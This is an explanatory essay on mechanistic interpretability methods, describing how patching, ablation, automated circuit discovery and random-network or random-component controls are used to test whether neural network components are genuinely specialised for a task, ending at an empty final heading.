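# Testing whether interpretability methods find genuinely specialised components in neural networks

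## What it means to say that a component is specialised

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in a stretch of text and predict what comes next. A typical finding is that certain parts of the model do a particular job. For example, a few dozen parts might pick out the indirect object of a sentence, or ensure that the year predicted for the end of a war is later than the year it began. Showing that those parts are specialised, meaning devoted to that job and of little use for anything else, takes further evidence, because a part can be vital to several jobs at once. A hospital's electricity supply, for example, is vital to both its operating theatre and its canteen.

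Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that editing a model's weights to correct one stored fact may change other behaviour if the same weights support many tasks. Similarly, disabling components to remove a dangerous ability could remove useful ones.

### Components, edges and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP block consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, usually a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

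All components communicate through one shared channel, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and everything that earlier components have added. At the end, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns these scores into probabilities.

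Because each component adds its output to what earlier components wrote, a head in layer 9 can read the output of a head in layer 2 directly. Each such connection is an edge, and the components and edges together form the model's computational graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have long favoured, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model's graph. There are so many because every head has three separate inputs, and each input can draw on everything in the earlier layers.

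A circuit is a small set of these components or edges that carries out a given behaviour. Hanna and colleagues define it as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour matches the whole model's, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. The size of the components also matters, because what is true of a whole MLP block may not be true of the neurons inside it. The models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

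### Patching and ablation

Researchers test what a component contributes by changing its output and observing the effect. The standard technique is activation patching. An activation is the value a component produces on a particular input, and patching replaces it with the value the same component produced on a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model.

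1. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run the model receives "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome".
3. In the patched run the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the prediction moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that separates the two landmarks. The researcher then repeats the patched run for the next component, and so on through the model. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the movement by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and rescaling it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean one:

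effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching one head. The effect is 2/8, or 0.25, so patching that head alone recovers a quarter of the gap.

Which components an experiment finds depends on the prompts it compares. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", using activations from "The Louvre is in" will locate the components that deal with the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the sentence will locate those that deal with the language. A component that behaves identically on both prompts does not show up, however heavily the model relies on it. If a component does show up, the experiment establishes only that it responds to this contrast in this task, because no other task was tested.

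The result also depends on the direction in which activations are inserted. The Eiffel Tower example uses denoising, which inserts clean activations into a corrupted run and shows which ones are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run and shows which ones are necessary to keep it. The two methods can disagree. Suppose that component C gives the right answer only if A and B both supply it with clean information. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C needs clean information from only one of them, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A has no effect because B still supplies clean information. This second arrangement occurs in real transformers, some of which contain backup heads that take over when researchers disable the head that normally does a job. A component can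 therefore matter a good deal and still look dispensable when researchers remove it on its own.

Ablation, a blunter method related to patching, removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to its value on a corrupted input, which is the same operation as noising.

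The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can change the result. Suppose a component writes the same vector into the residual stream whatever the text, and later layers have come to depend on that vector. Zero ablation would badly damage the model's performance, but mean and resample ablation would have no effect, since the average and the resampled value both equal the original. Zero is also not a special neutral value, and setting an activation to zero may put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, causing failures unrelated to the task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier argument that averages have the same problem, and prefers to swap in values from other inputs.

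### Automated search

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value passing along the edge with the corrupted value, and measures how far the reduced graph's output is from the full model's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If cutting the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. A higher threshold generally gives a smaller circuit. ACDC never revisits an edge, so when two edges could serve the same function, which one remains can depend on which it tried first.

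ACDC has to run the model afresh for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with calculus. It uses the gradient of the loss, where the loss is a number that rises as the model does worse on the task and the gradient is its slope at the receiving component's input. Multiplying the slope by the change in activation gives an estimate of what patching would have done:

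estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give estimates for all edges at once. However, the slope at a single point can mislead. If the loss is flat at the clean activation, the estimate is near zero, even if the real swap would move the activation far enough to change the loss sharply.

The remedy that Hanna and colleagues propose is EAP-IG, where the last two letters stand for integrated gradients. It blends the corrupted and clean inputs in m steps along a straight line between them, computes the gradient at each step (g₁, g₂ and so on) and uses the average:

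score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Five steps are enough in practice. The blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP cannot do this because at the clean input it compares the model with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its slope is zero for every edge. Once all edges have scores, the researcher builds a circuit from those with the largest absolute scores, because selecting by plain score would drop edges that make the right answer less likely.

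### Scoring a circuit

EAP-IG scores are estimates, so the resulting circuit still has to face a real intervention. The usual test is faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit running alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The researcher runs the model on a clean input, sends corrupted activations along every edge outside the circuit, and rescales the result in the same way as for patching:

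faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

If the full model reaches a logit difference of 4 on clean inputs and −4 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 7/8, or about 0.88. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it recovers none of the model's performance. Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can outperform the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) object that "faithfulness" had come to cover two aims, so *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a separate metric for each. One metric rewards circuits for performing the task well, and the other for staying close to the model's behaviour, including its errors.

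Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour on its own. A circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. Neither property implies the other, since a circuit can be sufficient but unnecessary where backup components exist, and a component that every signal must pass through can be necessary while producing nothing on its own. Removing any sizeable part of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani measure necessity against the removal of a random set of components, equal to the circuit in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 80% with the random set removed and 20% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 20)/90, or about 0.67.

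Researchers often compare two circuits by counting the components they share. Jaccard overlap is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical sets score 1 and disjoint sets score 0. Two circuits of 20 components with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Whether that is high depends on how large the circuits are relative to the model. Two circuits that each contain a random half of the model's components would also score about 0.33, whereas two that each contain a random tenth would score only about 0.05.

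### Important, specific, different

None of these measures establishes specialisation. The whole network is perfectly faithful on every task it can do, and removing it destroys performance on all of them, but it isn't specialised for any of them. Discussions of circuits tend to conflate three claims: that a component is important for a task, that it is specific to that task, and that two tasks use different mechanisms. In a hypothetical example that shows the difference, a researcher ablates three components of a model one at a time and records how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses on tasks A and B.

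| Component removed | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 58 |
| Y | 40 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 35 |

The column for B shows that X is about as important for task B as it is for task A. X is quite possibly important for everything else the model does too, perhaps because it handles some early processing that all text requires. Y matters less to A than X does, but it is the better candidate for a component specialised in A because its importance is more specific to that task. Anyone who tested only A would miss this difference, rank X first, and might well name X after the task.

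Specialisation can be measured in two ways, which have different weaknesses. Reading along a row compares two tasks under the same damage. The difference is 2 points for X, 38 for Y and 34 for Z. A fragile task will look special on this measure. Li and Subramani read down a column. Their specificity gap is the loss on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average loss on that task from removing other tasks' circuits. If Y is the circuit for A and Z is the circuit for B, the gap is 39 points for A and 33 for B. This measure cancels out the task's fragility, but a circuit that is bigger than the others will look special because removing it does more damage to every task.

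Y's row alone would not show that Y is specialised for task A, because A might just be the more fragile task, so that modest damage almost anywhere shows up in A first. Neuropsychologists ran into this problem with brain-injured patients. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, cites Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 discussion of temporal lobe damage that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If touch survives such damage, sight might only be more vulnerable. Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who had impaired touch and intact sight, and he called the combination a double dissociation. Y and Z form a double dissociation because removing Z hurts B and leaves A nearly untouched, so A cannot merely be the more fragile task.

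Davies finds two questions in Teuber's discussion that apply well to circuits. The first, localisation, is whether a function depends on a particular region and not on others. The second, dedication, is whether that region serves only that function. Circuit discovery searches for locations, whereas calling a component specialised is a claim about dedication.

A double dissociation does not prove that two tasks rely on separate modules, and Davies treats that conclusion as an inference to the best explanation. One rival explanation is a resource artefact, which Bullinaria (2005) discusses in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Suppose that removing component P lowers the score on task A by 10 points and on task B by 30, while removing Q lowers them by 60 and 40. This pattern suggests that P is a component for B and Q is a component for A. But removing Q does more damage to both tasks, so a single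 shared resource could explain all four numbers if a small shortage is enough to harm B and a large one harms A severely. A single shared resource cannot explain the results for Y and Z, because removing Y hurts A more than removing Z does but hurts B less. Removing Y would therefore have to reduce the resource both more and less than removing Z does.

It is harder to rule out that a double dissociation arose by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network they built with a single mechanism, and argue that these are the tails of a bell curve. If a network is damaged often enough, some lesions will happen to favour one task and some the other. A researcher who ablates a thousand components and then presents the two most lopsided results has this problem, and needs to repeat the measurement on fresh data.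 *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which applies the lesion method to pretrained transformers, cites an earlier finding by Plaut and Shallice that graded damage to a small network could produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

Even a solid double dissociation doesn't establish that A and B use different mechanisms. Y and Z could be two copies of the same machinery attached to different inputs, as a company might run the same payroll software in two offices. Conversely, X might contain some neurons that serve only A and others that serve only B, so that the tasks share a component but not a mechanism. Low Jaccard overlap is weaker evidence still, because two circuits may differ only in which of several equally good edges the search kept. A more direct check is the transfer test, which runs a circuit found in one condition on data from another. *Many Circuits,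 One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "phantom specialisation" for circuits that differ in structure but compute the same thing.

### Controls

A negative control checks how often a method reports a specialised circuit where none exists, by applying it to a case where the effect is known to be absent. For example, a researcher might run the same search on a network with random weights, which has learned no task. If the result looks much the same as on the trained model, it is not evidence about what the trained model learned.

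A positive control is a case where the effect is known to be present, such as a model whose circuit the researchers know in advance. It matters most when a study finds nothing. Suppose a researcher compares the circuits for two kinds of input and sees no difference in what they compute. There may be no difference, or the method may have missed it because the ablation was too crude or because the difference lies between neurons inside an MLP block that the method treats as a single unit. If the same procedure detects a difference in a model that certainly has one, the null result is better evidence that the two circuits compute the same thing.

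A null result counts only against effects that the test was likely to detect. A method that detects a 60-point difference in a positive control may still miss one of 2 points. On a test of 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a true difference of 2 points would usually be indistinguishable from sampling error. Statisticians call the probability of detecting an effect of a given size the power of a test. Bayat Makou and colleagues account for it by stating the smallest advantage that their transfer test would detect 80% of the time.

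## Random networks and random component sets as negative controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. An analysis standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

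*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks, using a network with random weights as the negative control in place of the dead fish.

The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random weights in place of the trained ones. The input is 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. At every layer, the analysis averages the activations over each sentence, splits the averages into principal components (the directions along which they vary most) and correlates each component with the label. Several of the correlations are significant at the usual 5% level.

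Chance alone would produce some of these correlations. If an analysis tests 600 combinations of layer and component at the 5% level, about 30 will pass even if no real correlation exists. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 600 would need a p-value below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The paper omits the correction on purpose, to imitate the salmon study, and says the correlations would probably not survive it.

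A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations, also scored above chance on the random BERT. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence but don't erase them, so a review containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful". A probe can learn this difference and predict the sentiment even though the network did not compute it.

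### Comparing a trained network with random ones

In cases like this, chance is the wrong baseline. The paper's appendix sets out a test that uses random networks instead. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network, repeats it on B random versions, and counts how many of them score at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, even with few random networks, but it means p can be no smaller than 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 random networks, or 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100.

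The appendix applies the test to three kinds of probe, each against 100 random networks. On film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the vectors for the individual words.

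The remaining probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the model Pythia-160m. The random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (R² of 0.45). With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was well beyond chance. So the trained layers do add something, but if they had been compared only with guessing, they would also have appeared to supply the geographic information already in the word vectors.

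As the geography probe shows, a null need not be fully random. Fully random weights test whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the other weights tests what the layers add to those vectors, and randomising a single block tests what that block adds. A random rotation of the activations preserves the distances between them but changes what information each neuron carries, so it suits claims about individual neurons. It would hardly affect an ordinary linear probe. Shuffled labels test whether the analysis can fit any labels it is given. The mildest null is a partly trained checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, which shows whether the finding depends on what the model learned later. Several of these nulls need no more than one extra pass through the model.

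Random networks do not catch every kind of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four:

- Estimation error, where the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or comes from uncorrected multiple tests.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example because no small circuit reproduces the behaviour.
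- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and random networks deal with much of the mismatch, but neither helps with non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest of the four problems. If two parallel pathways each carry the right answer, a circuit containing either one is perfectly faithful, and both circuits could easily outperform any random network.

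### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known case of a method that gives similar results on trained and random language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a single concept. There are usually too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers show a language model passages on which a latent is active and ask it to explain the latent. To score the explanation, they give it to a language model along with passages in which certain tokens are highlighted, and ask whether the latent was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

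Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. The third was the model before its first training step. They also fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, a case in which the interpretability scores should fall to chance.

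In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the fresh-noise case stayed near chance. On measures of how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, the random networks were also broadly closer to the trained one than to the noise.

The likely reason is that each word still has a consistent vector in a random network, and random layers preserve some of that structure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a handful, and "active on this word" is an easy explanation to get right. In the trained network, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but the random networks showed no such trend. Selectivity for an input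 is therefore poor evidence of learned specialisation, since a latent that responds to exactly one word is about as selective as a component can be, and networks that have learned nothing contain many of them.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores fail to show autoencoders finding anything extra in trained models, which leaves open that they do. They also allow that a random network does compute something, if only by passing on the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might be describing this correctly. Earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was wider in their smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more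 from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### Causal abstraction

Probes and autoencoders only read activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that methods that intervene on the network can go wrong too. They studied causal abstraction, a framework in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

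Suppose a prompt introduces Juana and then Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name. If a researcher overwrites the variable with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi".

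To test whether a network works the same way as the algorithm, the researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that converts an activation vector into new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from the other sentence, converts the vector back and runs the rest of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

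Most work restricts the map to linear functions. When Sutter and colleagues used neural networks as maps, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but their most powerful map was nearly perfect at every step from the first.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The most important are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Roughly speaking, if an activation still identifies the input, a powerful enough map can look up the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and write in an activation that produces it. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs. The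 theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task, so the evidence about them comes from the experiments.

The same experiments also partly support the framework. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. When the training and test sentences used different names, accuracy on the test set was low, so the map had not found a general way in which the network tracked who was giving. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. They connect the problem to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which convinced many that a system needs more than a mapping between its physical states and computational states to count as computing.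 They argue that the best way to decide which maps to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction. Testing on unseen names is a simple way to do this.

Restricting the maps to linear ones only partly solves the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a normal English model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but its output is not used, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" can then change "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. The researchers also found such features in pretrained models, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Comparisons with random networks may well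 fail to reveal this error, because the false feature relies on a direction that the model did learn to use.

### Random components in a trained network

Comparison with a random network can show that a finding depends on training, but not that the identified components matter more than others in the same model. The natural control for this is a random set of components from the trained model.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to turn this into formal tests. They examined six published circuits. Two were known because they came from small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models, one each for identifying indirect objects, picking a later year, continuing a repeated sequence and completing a Python function's documentation.

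Shi and colleagues' three strictest tests compare a circuit with an ideal. On a given example, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the full model as to score below it. With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should produce scores unrelated to the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should matter more than edges from a random path added as padding. Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The repeated-sequence circuit passed two and the documentation circuit one, while the indirect-object and later-year circuits, both from GPT-2 small, passed none. They could delete about half the edges of the later-year circuit without making it less faithful.

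The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The two from GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, although a random circuit of that size is still likely to lack some edge that the behaviour needs. In the tests of necessity, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing an equal number of random edges from outside it. But when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit, removing the documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing random edges.

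When Shi and colleagues ablated components by replacing their activations with those from corrupted inputs, removing all of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing only the indirect-object or later-year circuit. This anomaly disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used random sets to check circuits that nobody had proposed in advance. The method first looks for heads that tend to be active together. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave any token, and counted the head as "on" if this was above the head's own median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how closely each pair of heads was linked after allowing for all the others, and a clustering algorithm to group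 strongly linked heads. Xu chose the number of clusters and the most promising cluster with the help of an earlier classification of the heads by what they attend to.

Heads can be active together without doing anything together, perhaps because they respond to the same input, so Xu then ran what the paper calls a closure test:

1. Run the model intact and record its loss, its accuracy and the logit of the correct token.
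2. Set the outputs of all heads in the cluster to zero and measure the change.
3. Do the same for five random sets of the same number of heads from outside the cluster.
4. Subtract the average change for the random sets from the change for the cluster, and divide by the standard deviation of the random sets.

A cluster passes only if it causes damage, and causes more than the random sets do. Xu ran this test on two ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and on a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 alternative MLP blocks and a router that chooses among them for each token. The synthetic text consisted of repeated patterns for the model to continue.

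| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, random sets | Difference in standard deviations | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | +1.8 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | +2.1 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | +36.4 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +2.0 | Pass |
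| OLMoE, natural (one group of examples) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 | Fail |

The passes vary in quality. In OLMo on synthetic text, removing five heads from the first layer did slightly more damage than removing all 16, which suggests that these five account for most of the layer's contribution. However, the intact model got only 1% of the synthetic examples right, so it had little accuracy to lose. On natural text the effect was substantial, with accuracy falling from 27.8% to 10.4%. As Xu points out, the figure of 36 standard deviations exaggerates this effect because the five random sets happened to give nearly identical results.

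Five random sets are also very few. Under the formula for random networks above, a cluster that beats all five gets a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17, and getting below 0.05 would take at least 20 sets. How the random sets are chosen may also matter. For the synthetic tests, Xu drew them from the cluster's own layers, and the differences were around two standard deviations. The general procedure allows heads from any layer. Both natural-text clusters in the ordinary models were in the first few layers, so some of their lead over the random sets could reflect the importance of early layers.

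Pythia's result on natural text depends on the choice of measure. Removing the heads barely raised the loss, but it lowered the correct token's logit by 3 points, 52 standard deviations more than removing the random sets did. Xu reads this as a sign that later layers partly make up for the missing heads, and recommends the logit as the main measure. That seems doubtful, because a logit can fall along with all the others and leave the probabilities unchanged. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that the heads matter.

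OLMoE shows why the ablation step is needed. On natural text, the clusters bore almost no relation to the earlier classification of the heads. Xu suspected that the links between heads changed with the router's choices, so he split the examples into four groups by routing pattern and clustered the heads separately in each. In one group of 637 examples, agreement with the earlier classification rose to 0.191, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Because the best of four small groups could score well by chance, Xu repeated the procedure with ten random splits. Their best groups averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, so the real split scored 3.05 standard deviations above that average.

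By the usual standards that is a real signal, but the 22 heads it led to were not a circuit for those examples. Removing them improved the model's predictions, reducing the loss by 0.65 within the group and by 1.25 on the other examples. Xu slightly overstates the failure by calling it consistent across measures, because within the group accuracy hardly changed and the correct token's logit fell, which indicates damage by Xu's own criteria. Zero ablation may also have contributed to the result, and Xu did not try other kinds. Even so, the random splits tested only whether the grouping of heads was real, and a grouping can be real even when removing its heads improves the model's predictions.

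Xu also ran the closure test on earlier checkpoints, which are a less extreme control than a random network. After a single training step, removing the Pythia heads that would later attend to the first token of a text had no distinguishable effect, as expected in a network that has learned almost nothing. Later checkpoints showed that a head's attention pattern is an unreliable guide to whether the model depends on it. In Pythia at step 512, the heads that attend to the previous token already had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them did not hurt prediction. In OLMo at step 1,000, the heads that would later attend to the first token had no visible pattern, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 6 standard deviations more than removing random heads did.

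A finding that beats random networks reflects something the model learned, and a set of heads that beats random sets matters more than most sets do. Neither result implies specialisation. A component like X in the earlier example, which was about equally important for two tasks, could easily pass both controls. OLMo's ten heads on natural text may be such a case. They sit in the first two layers, and removing them damages the prediction of ordinary text in general, as one would expect if they do early processing that many tasks share. Li and Subramani's matched random sets are a stricter control, but they too show only that the circuit is unusually important for the task it was tested on.

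## Removing one task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks

To find out whether a circuit matters to other tasks as much as to its own, a researcher has to remove it and test the model on those tasks. Li and Subramani did this for every combination of six tasks and six circuits in each of five models.

### The design

Two of the tasks require calculation, either adding two-digit numbers or evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Two require finding something in the prompt, either the indirect object of a sentence or the colour of an object (a multiple-choice task called CopyColors). The last two, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, are the easier and harder parts of a set of multiple-choice science questions. The models have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

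Li and Subramani searched for circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient under altered rules, such as treating attention patterns as constants. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of the model as that example's circuit. The task's circuit is everything that appears in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks and once with single MLP neurons. Then they set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new questions.

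The random control sets came from outside the circuit and matched it in size and type. Matching by type is important because an MLP block contributes far more to the model's output than an attention head, so removing a control set made up mostly of heads would do too little damage for a fair comparison. Such a match is not always possible. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only about two for the control set, so necessity scores for circuits like this one deserve little weight.

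The specificity gap avoids the problem by comparing the loss from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

Suppose removing the ARC Easy circuit lowers a model's accuracy on ARC Easy by 60 points. Removing the circuits for addition, logic, indirect objects and colours lowers it by 15, 20, 20 and 25 points, and removing the ARC Challenge circuit lowers it by 50. These five losses average 26 points, so the gap is 60 − 26 = 34 points.

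In this invented example, the gap would be 40 points without ARC Challenge and 10 points with ARC Challenge as the only comparison. The real ARC neuron circuits have a Jaccard overlap of between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on the model, while no other pair of tasks exceeds 0.19 under either method. A specificity gap therefore always depends on the comparison tasks, and choosing very different tasks will make almost any circuit look more specialised.

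### Whole components and single neurons

The results depend on whether the circuit consists of whole components or neurons. In the table, reuse is the share of an example's own circuit that the task circuit covers.

| Circuit made of | Method | Median reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
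| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Whole-component circuits recur across examples, but removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Even the 5.4-point difference under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points each. In the other three models, the difference is within about a point of zero.

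When circuits are made of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowers its score by nearly 30 points more than removing another task's circuit does. But the neurons shared by most examples make up only about 4% of any one example's circuit, so the task circuit leaves out most of the neurons that the search identified as important for each question.

Overlap between the tasks' circuits accounts for much of this difference. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 when they consist of whole components, and close to zero when they consist of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. One of the other three is a head in layer 15 that attends strongly to the digits in addition problems, to "true" and "false" in logic problems, and to the names in indirect-object sentences, so someone who had studied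 only addition might have called it a digit head.

Shared components are also weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues inferred a shared algorithm after finding that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. But Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between the components used for addition and those used for science questions, so a shared component may be one that the model needs for every task.

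### What a small gap can hide

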